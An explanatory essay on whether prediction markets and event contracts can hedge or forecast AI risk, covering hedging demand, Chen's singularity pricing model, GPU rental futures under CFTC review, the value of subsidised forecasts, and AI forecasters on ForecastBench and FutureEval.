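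If hedgers push the price of a Yes contract to 13 cents when the event's probability is 10%, a reader who takes the price as a probability will read it as 13%. Competition between sellers should bring the price down, but they have to set aside 87 cents for each contract, and an AI shock could hurt their other investments at the same time. They will want some reward for that risk. Hedging can also make a price too low. An AI company that would suffer if progress stalled might buy No, which makes Yes cheaper. To correct for hedging, a reader would need to know who is hedging and how much they are willing to pay.

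### Do people hedge events or prices?

Whitaker and Mazlish thought prediction markets lacked savers and gamblers, and doubted that hedgers would make up for their absence. They argued in Works in Progress that people want protection from changes in market prices, not from single events. An investor who fears a new law can buy options that pay if share prices fall, whether the law or something else causes the fall. When firms did want to hedge a specific risk, such as interest rates or a default, the financial industry had been inventing products to do so since the early 1980s. In 2024, Kalshi's three most popular markets were all on US interest rates, which people could already trade through futures.

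Kalshi has attracted many professional investors since then. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, reports that their trading rose from $622.7 million in April to $26.3 billion in October. But sports still dominate the exchange, and financial and economic contracts made up less than 1% of its total volume in the 30 days before 20 November. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that some of the institutions make markets, some take the other side of parlays and the rest bet against small traders' mistakes, but none of these activities is hedging.

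One broker, Greenlight Commodities in Houston, arranges hedges on Kalshi. It first offered event contracts to its power and gas clients, expecting at least a small trial trade on weekly gas storage figures, but nobody made one. An environmental hedge fund made the first trade in April 2026, on California's auction of carbon allowances. When Chernikova interviewed a Greenlight director, the firm had about five active clients, and a typical trade was $100,000 to $250,000. The director said that every trade so far had been a genuine hedge. But Greenlight generally doesn't know what else its clients own, so it can't tell how much the hedges saved them.

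The Information's *How Kalshi Is Spinning Up New Markets for Big Investors* describes Kalshi's efforts to attract more hedging by designing contracts for funds and companies. So far, the evidence mostly supports Whitaker and Mazlish, but their argument is weaker for AI because it assumes that the damage will show up in the price of something people already trade. If AI replaces a worker, the loss is in wages, which nobody trades, and share prices may rise.

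### Workers and graduates

One of Fradkin and Karger's proposed employment contracts might suit a customer-service worker who earns $40,000 a year, since it could pay if national employment in her occupation fell below a stated number. If the chance of such a fall is 10%, and her chance of losing her own job is 40% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, her total risk of losing her job is 8.5%. The contract would pay in only 47% of the cases in which she loses her job. When it did pay, she would still have her job 60% of the time.

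Buying $20,000 of this protection at 13 cents costs her $2,600, or 6.5% of her pre-tax salary. Her expected loss is only $600, but she has to pay the full amount upfront, and the payout will probably not arrive when she needs it.

Private insurance against losing her job would track a worker's loss much better than a contract on national employment. But insurers struggle to sell it, because the people who expect to be laid off are the most eager to buy it. The employment contract avoids this problem, since the worker can't influence the national figure and probably knows no more about it than the seller. Many AI hedges involve the same trade-off, because buyers can more easily predict or affect a payout that closely follows their own losses.

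Graduates could lose decades of earnings, but Fradkin and Karger's longest contracts would last five years. Many also have debts instead of savings, so they can't afford the premium. Unemployment benefits cost workers little directly, but the payments run out, and someone who has never had a job may not qualify.

### AI shares as a partial hedge

A worker with savings could buy shares in AI companies, which should do well if AI replaces people. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who do this. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's outline and a preface, and AI agents produced most of the rest.

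In the model, a singularity is a sudden leap in AI productivity that moves income from ordinary households to the owners of AI. In any year it has probability p. If it happens, the main version of the model assumes that:

- Total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before.
- AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow 3.2-fold, while those of other companies grow 1.2-fold.
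- The household values an extra dollar 0.75⁻⁴ times as much as before, or about 3.2 times. The exponent reflects how strongly it dislikes risk.

AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, so it values them more. If p is 1%, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares for 13.3 times theirs. If p is 0.1%, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8. The gap narrows if some singularities kill everyone, because shares are worthless in those cases. If each singularity has a one-in-five chance of causing extinction and p is still 1%, AI shares sell for 1.7 times as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, instead of twice as much.

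The paper doesn't price event contracts, but its formula implies that the household would pay about 3.1 cents for a contract with a 1% chance of paying $1 in a singularity, if the exchange paid full interest. Hedging could therefore make a rare AI disaster look about three times as likely as it is, a much larger distortion than in the 13-cent example.

AI shares are only a partial hedge because the household can't buy much of the capital that will profit from AI. Founders and early investors own some of it, and some will belong to companies that don't exist yet. If the household could trade all of it, markets would be complete, meaning the household could insure against every outcome. It would then keep its share of consumption and be 50% better off after a singularity. The paper's formula implies that AI shares would sell for only about 9.1 times dividends, and other shares for 8.8, at a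 p of 1%.

Chen also uses the model to explain why people might oppose AI. In one example, a singularity has a 70% chance of benefiting a very risk-averse household, but the household would still give up 1% of its consumption forever to prevent it. With complete markets, the same household would allow AI development. Chen warns in the preface that the general result behind this example is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. The example includes a 5% risk of extinction, so it is at best an illustration.

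The evidence for the model is loose. The paper notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ share index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This fits a hedging motive, but it would also happen if investors expected AI companies to make a lot of money.

Chen's households hedge through share prices rather than event contracts, much as Whitaker and Mazlish would expect. But in the model, this can leave a large loss uncovered. An event contract could help by offering more protection for less money upfront. A worker who wants to gain $50,000 if AI shares triple must first own $25,000 of them. Contracts at 13 cents each with the same payout cost $6,500, though the worker loses $1,500 of this on average, whereas shares usually earn a return.

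Event contracts on an exchange that requires full stakes can't draw on future AI wealth, because sellers must put up the money now. To offer $50,000 of protection to each of a million workers at 13 cents per $1 contract, sellers would have to set aside $43.5 billion. Future AI billionaires might be willing to promise that money, but they can't deposit it today.

### Employers, AI companies and governments

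Large listed employers have little reason to hedge, because their shareholders can buy AI shares themselves. A hedge helps such a company mainly by preventing an expensive crisis. Owners of small firms have more reason to hedge, since most of their wealth may be in one business, but they have less money for premiums and still face basis risk, the risk that the payout won't match their losses. Employers that plan to replace staff with AI worry instead that AI will stay expensive. A long-term supply agreement with an AI company would address that directly.

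An AI company could lose billions of dollars if a government banned one of its products. It could easily afford the premium on a contract that paid out in the event of a ban, and the money would arrive when the company needed it. But the company lobbies on such decisions and may know about them before the public does, so sellers would expect to be at a disadvantage and would charge a high price. The company has also already passed some of the risk to investors by selling them shares.

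Governments would collect less income tax and pay more benefits if AI displaced many workers. National employment figures would track this loss well, but no group of traders could cover it. Traders might also worry that a government could influence the figures it publishes. Governments can usually borrow after a shock instead of buying protection beforehand.

Chen sees governments as providers of insurance rather than buyers of it. In one scenario, a singularity makes total output ten times as large, but ordinary households' consumption halves. If the government then taxed AI owners' consumption at 30% and wasted 27% of the proceeds, it could raise households' consumption to 3.5 times its pre-singularity level. This assumes that the government can still tax AI owners.

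### Insurance for AI accidents

Ordinary insurance is usually a better hedge than an event contract for accidents at a single company. Suppose an accounting firm loses $300,000 because its AI agent sends clients' records to the wrong people. An insurer could cover that loss, minus the deductible. A contract on total AI accidents nationwide would probably pay nothing, because one firm's mistake would barely change the total.

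Accidents that hit many companies at once are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the accidents are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than $140 million. But if every customer uses the same AI model and a single flaw causes all the claims, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Its average yearly payout is still $100 million, but paying $10 billion in one year could bankrupt it.

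Insurers are the most plausible buyers of contracts on AI accidents. They have money for premiums, and a contract on losses across the whole industry would fit their worst case fairly well. They already buy similar protection against hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a stated disaster occurs. These bonds are an exception to the claim that people don't hedge events. A similar bond for AI would need a reliable count of losses, which is hard to produce when companies can keep accidents quiet. Insurers can instead buy cover from reinsurers, limit the size of their policies or refuse to cover AI at all. If they refuse, their customers may want event contracts of their own.

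Insurance premiums also imply forecasts. If an insurer charges $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover and expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims, it is assuming a yearly risk of about 1.2%. But outsiders rarely see what a customer pays, and the premium reflects only the policyholder's insured losses, leaving out harm above the policy's limit and harm to people who would have no one to sue.

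### Futures on computing power

The clearest demand for an AI hedge is for one against changes in the price of computing power. AI developers rent graphics chips (GPUs) by the hour. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, announced futures on the rent of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. In a futures contract, the two sides agree on a price now and later settle the difference between that price and the market price. Each of CME's contracts would cover one month's rent for one chip. Trading was due to start on 5 October.

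Data-centre operators can sell GPU rental futures to fix the rent they earn, and AI developers can buy them to limit the rent they pay (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*).

Suppose a developer expects to rent 1,000 B200 chips for a month next year and buys 1,000 futures at $6 an hour, worth about $4.4 million in total. If the market rent rises to $8, the rental bill rises by $1.46 million, but the futures gain the same amount. If the developer's supplier charges $8 while the index behind the futures rises only to $7, the futures gain just $730,000, which covers half of the increase. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns of this mismatch, called basis risk, because rents depend on the chip, the location and the terms of the agreement.

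Lenders to data centres would want to sell futures as well. Many accept chips as collateral, so a fall in chip rents could make borrowers default just as the collateral loses value. CME planned contracts for dates up to three years ahead, which may be too short for some loans. Lenders could instead make smaller loans, charge more interest, require the borrower to have a tenant on a multi-year contract, or bet against AI shares. According to Kutler (2026), the trading entrepreneur Don Wilson expects compute hedges to reduce the cost of capital. Wilson's firm, DRW, has an interest in such hedges because it backs Silicon Data, which compiles CME's indexes.

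Futures need not cost hedgers anything on average. If data-centre operators want to sell about as many futures as AI developers want to buy, the two can hedge each other at a fair price. Informed traders earn a reward for taking the other side only when one group wants to trade more than the other. Even so, the prospect of this business attracted traders without any sponsor. The trading firm Jump had set up a dedicated team and intended to act as a market maker, and DRW planned to use three teams, according to *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), a report on 金融界, a Chinese financial news site that relays the Financial Times and other outlets.

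### Why CME's futures are late

US exchanges may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, and the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, was unsure whether contracts on computing power would qualify. In August it asked for public comments. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. But buyers and sellers agree most prices privately, and a few large suppliers may be able to influence them. Unlike oil, computing power also can't be stored and sold later.

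The index matters because a supplier could profit by manipulating it. Suppose a supplier has sold 50,000 monthly futures and can lower the index by 10 cents by renting out 100,000 hours at $1 below the market price. It would lose $100,000 on the rentals but gain $3.65 million on the futures. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the AI startup Compute Desk, told the CFTC that someone would probably manipulate an index built on short-term rentals, because those markets are small and cheap to influence. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, thought compute futures could be useful in principle but worried that related companies could trade with each other to give a false impression of demand.

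Among supporters, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that trading could move abroad if the US had no market of its own. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) describes a proposal for contracts on the price of AI models' output as well as on chip rents. Kalshi favoured separate contracts for different chips (Bulusu, 2026, *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*). The CFTC received more than 100 responses in all (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

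The CFTC extended its review in September, so CME missed its October start. On 4 November CME agreed to wait at least another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list similar contracts in the meantime. 金融界 reports that trading is unlikely to begin before early 2027, so the futures were still under review in December 2026. CME's rival Intercontinental Exchange also plans compute futures with the data company Ornn, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026).

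CME's condition was probably aimed at Kalshi, which had already listed contracts on chip rents. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned why his own contracts needed such a long review. In September, the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to take down its AI price tracker because of national security concerns, according to *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026).

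Polymarket's contracts on chip rents come in sets. Macro Markets, a site that displays Polymarket's prices, shows one on the average rent of Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2026:

| Average rent above | Price as a probability |
|---|---|
| $5.00 an hour | 99% |
| $5.25 | 98% |
| $5.50 | 91% |
| $5.75 | 81% |
| $6.00 | 67% |

A set like this gives more detail than a single futures price. A future priced at $6 could mean that traders are confident of $6, or that they expect either $4 or $8. Here, the last two rows imply a 14% chance that the rent will be between $5.75 and $6.00. But event contracts are an awkward hedge for a developer, because a contract on "above $6.00" pays the same whether the rent ends at $6.01 or $9.

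### What chip rents reveal about AI risk

If chip futures for 2029 doubled in price, traders would probably be expecting much more use of AI. The CFTC suggests that such prices could help people discover general trends in AI adoption. They could also help forecasters who estimate AI progress from how much computing power companies use. But chip rents also rise when chips are scarce or electricity is expensive, and they fall as a chip gets older, even if AI is advancing quickly.

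Better software lets the same chip do more work, so AI use could grow while chip rents fall. This is one reason to add contracts on the price of AI models' output. If those prices fell much faster than rents, traders could tell that efficiency was improving.

Neither kind of price shows whether AI is safe. Rents could double because AI models are curing diseases or because criminals are using them to attack banks, and a data-centre operator would earn the same either way. A serious accident could also move rents in either direction, since governments might restrict AI, which would reduce demand for chips, or companies might rent more chips to defend themselves.

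Hedgers in these markets would therefore pay traders to study chip supply, electricity and demand for AI. Traders would study AI accidents only as far as they affected rents over the next three years, and might reasonably ignore dangers that would appear later.

### When a hedge rewards harm

A hedge can also make an accident more likely. Suppose an AI company would lose $1 million in an accident that has a 10% chance of happening. For $50,000 it can run a test that cuts the chance to 2%, which saves it $80,000 on average, so the test is worth running. If the company first buys a million contracts that each pay $1 if the accident happens, the payout would cover its loss, so it has no financial reason to run the test. If it buys three million contracts, an accident would earn it $2 million, minus the price of the contracts. The people harmed receive nothing from the contracts.

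To limit this, insurers normally pay no more than the customer's actual loss and leave the customer to bear part of it. They can also charge less to companies that take precautions. An exchange doesn't usually ask whether a buyer has anything to lose. It can limit how many contracts each trader holds and ban people who might influence the outcome, but a determined trader can use a friend's account.

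Fradkin and Karger's remedy is to base contracts on totals too large for one trader to shift. This works less well for AI accidents than for employment, because a few companies supply the most widely used models and one company's carelessness could change the national figure. The temptation to shift the total also grows with the amount of money at stake, which would be large in a market big enough to protect insurers.

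Licensed exchanges may be barred from offering contracts on some AI disasters. In 2024 Whitaker and Mazlish listed terrorism and war among the subjects that US rules prohibited, which would rule out a contract on terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. A city or hospital that wanted protection against such an attack would have to rely on insurance or the government.

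## When a subsidy is worth its cost

Gamblers already pay for forecasts of which AI model will lead next month, and hedgers may soon pay for forecasts of chip rents. Most questions about AI risk attract neither group. That doesn't mean they all deserve a subsidy, because a forecast can be accurate and still be no use to anyone. A sponsor can test a proposal with four questions:

1. Does gambling or hedging already fund the forecast?
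2. Would a better forecast change somebody's decision?
3. Does anyone hold the missing information, or could anyone find it?
4. Is a market cheaper than hiring a few good forecasters?

A subsidised market makes sense only if the answer to the first question is no and the answers to the others are yes.

The first is usually quick to check. Anyone who wants the odds on US interest rates can look at futures prices, surveys of economists or Kalshi. Asterisk concludes that the heavy trading on rates and inflation mostly repeats what other sources show, only faster. Speed can be useful, as in March 2026, when news of the Iran war quickly raised Polymarket's odds of higher US inflation. But bettors moved those odds without a subsidy, so a sponsor had no reason to add money.

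### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a government agency is deciding whether to spend $10 million to protect hospitals against cyberattacks by AI agents. If a serious attack comes within two years, the protection will prevent $20 million of damage. Otherwise the money is wasted. The programme is therefore worth funding if the chance of an attack is above 50%. The agency estimates the chance at 60%, so it plans to go ahead.

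The agency could commission a better forecast first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the forecasters will estimate 30% and a 95% chance that they will estimate about 62%. At 30%, the programme would prevent only $6 million of damage on average, so cancelling it would save $4 million. At 62%, the agency would go ahead as planned and the forecast would make no difference. The forecast is therefore worth up to 5% of $4 million, or $200,000, which economists call the value of information.

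The value of the research depends on how close the agency is to changing its decision. In Works in Progress, Whitaker and Mazlish argued that people will usually do the same thing whether they think an event is 60% or 63% likely, and often even at 75%. The agency would protect the hospitals at any of these figures. Research that could only move its estimate to 57% or 63% would be worth nothing to it, however accurate.

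But three percentage points can matter when an agency is close to the break-even point. If the programme cost $12.3 million, it would break even at 61.5%. The agency would reject it at 60% and fund it at 63%, gaining $300,000 on average.

| What the research could show | Programme cost | What the agency does | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (a 5% chance) or about 62% | $10 million | Cancels at 30% | $200,000 |
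| The same, but a 30% forecast is right only half the time | $10 million | Cancels at 30%, and is sometimes wrong to | $50,000 |
| 57% or 63%, equally likely | $10 million | Goes ahead either way | $0 |
| 57% or 63%, equally likely | $12.3 million | Goes ahead only at 63% | $150,000 |

In the second row, the actual chance of an attack is 60% in half of the cases where the forecasters report 30%. The agency should therefore treat a reported 30% as 45%, and cancelling saves only $1 million on average.

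### Forecasts that nobody uses

The calculation assumes that the agency will act on what it learns, but agencies often don't. No hospital system or disease-tracking body seems to have used Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets. According to Asterisk, Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on health, technology and global risks over more than ten years, with little effect on institutions. Individuals can respond more easily. Schwarz, for example, cancelled a trip in February 2020 after reading about COVID-19 on Metaculus, and avoided being stranded.

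A decision-maker can commit in advance to acting on a forecast. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay from the forecasting group Sentinel, suggests that a funder could promise to release $100 million for defence when a trusted forecast of a major AI-enabled cyberattack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. The funder doesn't have to believe the attack is likely, since it spends nothing if the forecast stays low. Forecasters also tend to work harder when they know someone will use their answers.

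People who hope to receive the money may try to move the forecast. In an LMSR with b set at $10,000, anyone can push a probability from 1% to 5% for $412, which is little compared with a share of $100 million. To guard against this, the funder would need a much deeper market, or would have to release the money only if the forecast stays above the threshold for several weeks and a separate panel agrees.

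### Can anyone find out?

A market is most useful when many people each know a little and the sponsor can't identify them. For example, staff at a dozen companies may have seen AI agents get around security controls without any of them knowing how common it is. A subsidy would reward each of them for trading on what they had seen, if the law and their contracts allowed it.

Other information doesn't exist until someone produces it. If the agency wants to know whether a model can break into hospital systems, it can pay a security team to test it. With a market, traders would decide whether the test was worth running, and they might all decide it wasn't.

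Some information can't be obtained with a subsidy of any size. Whitaker and Mazlish objected to the idea that accurate knowledge of the future already exists and markets only need to collect it. The Sentinel essay guesses that geopolitical forecasts are good only up to a few years ahead, and that the limit for AI may be much shorter. It also warns that the real threat may be one nobody has listed. If that is the main worry, the agency might do better to spend its $200,000 on a team that can respond to any kind of attack.

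Attracting more specialists may not fill the gap either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found them only about as accurate as superforecasters on near-term questions.

### Hiring is often cheaper

Suppose the hospital research takes $20,000 of one analyst's time. The agency can hire the analyst for that sum and also get a written explanation. An LMSR would need a b of about $2.1 million to give a trader the same expected reward, because the research has a 95% chance of barely moving the forecast. If traders learned the outcome before the market closed, the agency could lose up to $1.9 million, far more than the forecast is worth.

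Whitaker and Mazlish reached a similar conclusion without this arithmetic. A subsidy has to reward many people to create a crowd, while an employer pays one team. Large trading firms would take an interest only if they could earn millions of dollars. Once a good team has produced a forecast, the extra accuracy from a market may not change anything.

The choice between subsidising a market and hiring forecasters is closer when the sponsor doesn't know whom to hire, or when the forecast has to stay up to date for years. A market also gives people a reason to speak up if the hired team is wrong. But for a single decision with a known date, a few forecasters with good records should be the starting point.

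### Why AI risk forecasts are undersupplied

A forecast may cost more than it is worth to any one organisation but much less than it is worth to many combined. Suppose 50 hospital groups, insurers and governments would each gain $10,000 from a public forecast of AI-enabled attacks that costs $100,000. Together they would gain $500,000, five times the cost. But none of them would pay $100,000 to gain $10,000, and each would prefer to read the forecast free while the others paid for it, which economists call free riding.

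Charging readers doesn't solve the problem, because market prices are usually public. Whitaker and Mazlish noted that even if an exchange showed its prices only to subscribers, the subscribers could pass them on.

The problem is worse for AI risk than for most subjects because a large accident would harm people in many countries, including people who never used the system that caused it. Many of them don't know they have a stake in the forecast, and future generations can't help pay for it. A company deciding whether to pay for a forecast will consider its own possible losses but ignore most of everyone else's.

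Whitaker and Mazlish gave three reasons for the scarcity of subsidised markets: their cost, the good alternatives, and free riding. Only the first two are reasons to think that the money would be wasted. Free riding explains why valuable forecasts go unfunded, so it supports paying for them collectively.

They pointed out that companies hire consultants, governments run intelligence agencies and charities work with economists, while almost none of them subsidise markets. These buyers want to know why something may happen and what would follow if they acted differently, and they cannot learn either from a price of 40 cents. De Neufville makes a similar complaint about single probabilities in general.

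The forecasts that institutions usually pay for are good evidence of what they need for their own decisions. They are weaker evidence of the value of forecasts that mostly benefit other people, because institutions would underpay for those even if prediction markets worked perfectly. The sensible response may be to fund a public expert panel, which would benefit people who don't pay just as much as a market would, and could also publish its reasons.

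### Governments, AI companies and pooled funds

Governments are the obvious funders because they can tax nearly everyone who benefits. Whitaker and Mazlish accepted that this could justify some subsidies. They mentioned the economist Scott Sumner's proposal for a subsidised market in future nominal GDP (the total money value of a country's output), which a central bank could use in setting policy. A government might similarly fund forecasts of AI-related unemployment, but it would be less willing to fund a market on whether its own AI regulator will fail.

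AI companies have the money to subsidise forecasts, and their products create the risks. Fradkin and Karger have asked them to contribute to markets on jobs and wages. But a company that pays for forecasts can direct its money away from questions that might embarrass it. An independent body could choose the questions instead, with each company paying in proportion to what it spends on training models. Making the fee compulsory would also stop any company from leaving its competitors to pay.

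A pooled fund can work without compulsion if enough beneficiaries cooperate. The 50 organisations above could each pledge $2,000, payable only if the pledges reach $100,000. Each would then get $10,000 of value for $2,000, and nobody would lose money if the plan failed. But if all 50 are needed, one refusal blocks the forecast. If the organiser allows for refusals by asking for more than $2,000, free riding becomes attractive again. Fradkin and Karger's unfunded appeal shows how hard it can be to get started.

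A rich donor could avoid these negotiations. The Sentinel essay describes putting $1 million of liquidity into each of 100 Polymarket questions about AI. If traders eventually won all of it, and each forecast had a 5% chance of changing a decision, each changed decision would have to be worth $20 million on average to cover the cost. That is possible for questions about national policy, but less likely for the lowest-ranked of the 100. The essay argues that the plan would improve public debate, but says that spending $100 million this way would be less efficient than making smaller grants to particular forecasting organisations.

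### When to keep a forecast private

Publishing a forecast lets more people benefit from it, but it can also help attackers. If a panel estimates which hospitals an AI agent could most easily attack, both attackers and defenders can use the list. Even a general forecast may redirect attackers. If defenders announce that they expect biological weapons and prepare accordingly, an attacker may choose something else.

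Whitaker and Mazlish thought governments might get more from private geopolitical forecasts than from public ones. US and British intelligence agencies have run internal prediction markets, which keep both the questions and the answers from adversaries. Privacy also weakens the free-rider problem, since the buyer can stop others from using the forecast.

Keeping a forecast private has drawbacks. Fewer people can contribute information or spot mistakes, and other organisations may pay to repeat the same work. A private forecast also can't settle a public argument about how dangerous AI is. An agency could publish the overall probability of an attack while keeping the likely targets secret.

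Forecasts may also help companies that are racing to build more powerful AI. Regulators could use a reliable prediction that a new training method will double models' coding ability by 2028 to judge how long they have to prepare, but investors could also use it to choose which companies to fund, and competitors could use it to decide what to copy. If the hospital forecast were worth $200,000 to the agency but had a 1% chance of causing $20 million of harm in this way, the expected harm would cancel out the benefit.

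Leading AI companies probably gain less than outsiders from public forecasts of AI capabilities, because they know more about their own models. That reasoning doesn't apply to smaller competitors or investors. A sponsor can reduce the danger by choosing questions that are mainly useful for safety, such as how often a given safeguard will fail, rather than which research method will produce the strongest model.

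### AI forecasters cut the price

The fourth question in the test now needs a third option, which is to ask an AI. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in August 2026 that an AI model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. At $100 an hour, his week would cost $4,000. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

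Cheaper forecasts make more questions worth asking. If an AI forecast costs $10 and has a 5% chance of changing a decision, it breaks even when the change is worth $200. A small business could use such a forecast to decide when to renew a software contract.

Unsponsored markets may benefit too. An AI forecaster that spends $20 and finds a 5-cent pricing error can recover the cost by trading 400 contracts, while a $20,000 analysis that finds the same error requires trading 400,000. Many thinly traded AI markets could supply 400 contracts.

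Cheap AI forecasts also reduce what a sponsor should pay human forecasters. Suppose the agency first asks an AI system about the hospital attack, and the chance that human forecasts will then change its decision falls from 5% to 1%. The human forecasts are now worth at most $40,000 instead of $200,000.

### ForecastBench: level with a 2024 baseline

All this depends on how good the AI forecasts are. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question. Dataset questions come from regularly published figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and are often about one-off events.

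In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

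The human forecasts in the comparison are old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, and the institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, and that some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July so far, could be answered from records. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its criticisms are fair.

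Its other objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than those prices. After correcting for the number of tests, it found none that were significantly more accurate, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

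ForecastBench also runs its own simpler models with and without the market price. Dominus found that they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. These models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so the price may help a system like Cassi's much less. Still, people who traded or forecast beforehand supply much of the accuracy that AI systems seem to achieve cheaply on this benchmark.

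### FutureEval: a fresher comparison

Metaculus's FutureEval, formerly the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series, recruits people to answer new questions each season. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 questions between January and April 2026, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Of those 99, 63 had Yes or No answers, 27 asked for a number and nine were multiple choice. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

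Metaculus combined the ten best bots into a team, chosen on questions that the Pros didn't answer, and compared it with the team of Pros. On a question that resolves Yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

so a negative average means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
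| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the Pros gave 70% to an event that happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports no statistically significant difference between the teams. Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

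This is stronger evidence than ForecastBench's because the human forecasts are recent and the Pros worked together. For short-range questions on public events, a sponsor now has little reason to expect a team of top forecasters to be more accurate than a team of the best bots. The choice of bots matters, because a team of all 274 in the summer contest scored −12.08.

Neither benchmark shows whether AI can forecast AI risk over the long run. FutureEval included questions about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March, but the spring questions all resolved by May. ForecastBench's human forecasts date from July 2024, so comparisons between them and AI forecasts can't yet cover outcomes more than about two and a half years ahead. An AI system may be able to write a persuasive analysis of unemployment in 2040, but nobody can check its forecast until then.

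### What people can still add

A human market has no proven advantage on those distant questions either. Its best use is to bring out information that AI systems can't find, since they can read only what someone has published or given them. An employee who knows that a safety test went badly, or a hospital manager who has seen three unreported attacks, can trade on that knowledge.

People may also make different mistakes from bots. In the spring FutureEval contest, the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. If one of these models underestimates a danger, many forecasts that seem independent may all be too low. Human traders increasingly use the same models for research, so a market won't remove this problem, but anyone who notices the error can profit by correcting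 it.

AI companies' models may be unreliable on questions about the companies themselves. A government would reasonably want a second opinion before relying on OpenAI's model to estimate the chance of an accident at OpenAI.

A sponsor that wants this second opinion can start an LMSR market at the AI system's forecast. If that forecast is 60% and nobody has a better one, the sponsor can close the market before the answer comes out and pay nothing. If a hospital manager has good reason to move the forecast to 80%, the subsidy pays for information that the AI system didn't have.

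## Who funds AI forecasting and how they are organised

Most sponsors of AI forecasting pay an organisation, which spends the money on staff, software and forecasters. They rarely put money into an AI market themselves. The main charitable funder has been Coefficient Giving, a US grant-maker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff choose projects and recommend grants, which donors fund. The biggest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

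### Coefficient Giving's forecasting programme

Open Philanthropy had been making forecasting grants since 2015. In January 2024, Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto were working on them full time, having taken over from the AI governance team (Tereick 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). They wanted decision-makers to use forecasts more, and forecasters to answer questions that could change those decision-makers' choices. Tereick said they weren't yet sure which kinds of project would work best.

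Open Philanthropy had already made several of its largest forecasting grants by then. A list in the comments on Tereick's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), a copy of the announcement, includes $8.5 million for Metaculus, about $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute, and $7,993,780 for ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, to develop two forecasting platforms. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists another $10,080,000 for the institute, awarded in February 2025 and spread over three years.

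Seventeen awards that Open Philanthropy made public, including these, total $38.9 million. The full amount must be higher because Metaculus, for example, also received support in 2019. The table groups the seventeen awards by stated purpose.

| Purpose | Amount | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting platforms and software | $19.8 million | Metaculus, $11.25 million |
| General research on forecasting | $16.7 million | Forecasting Research Institute, nearly all of it |
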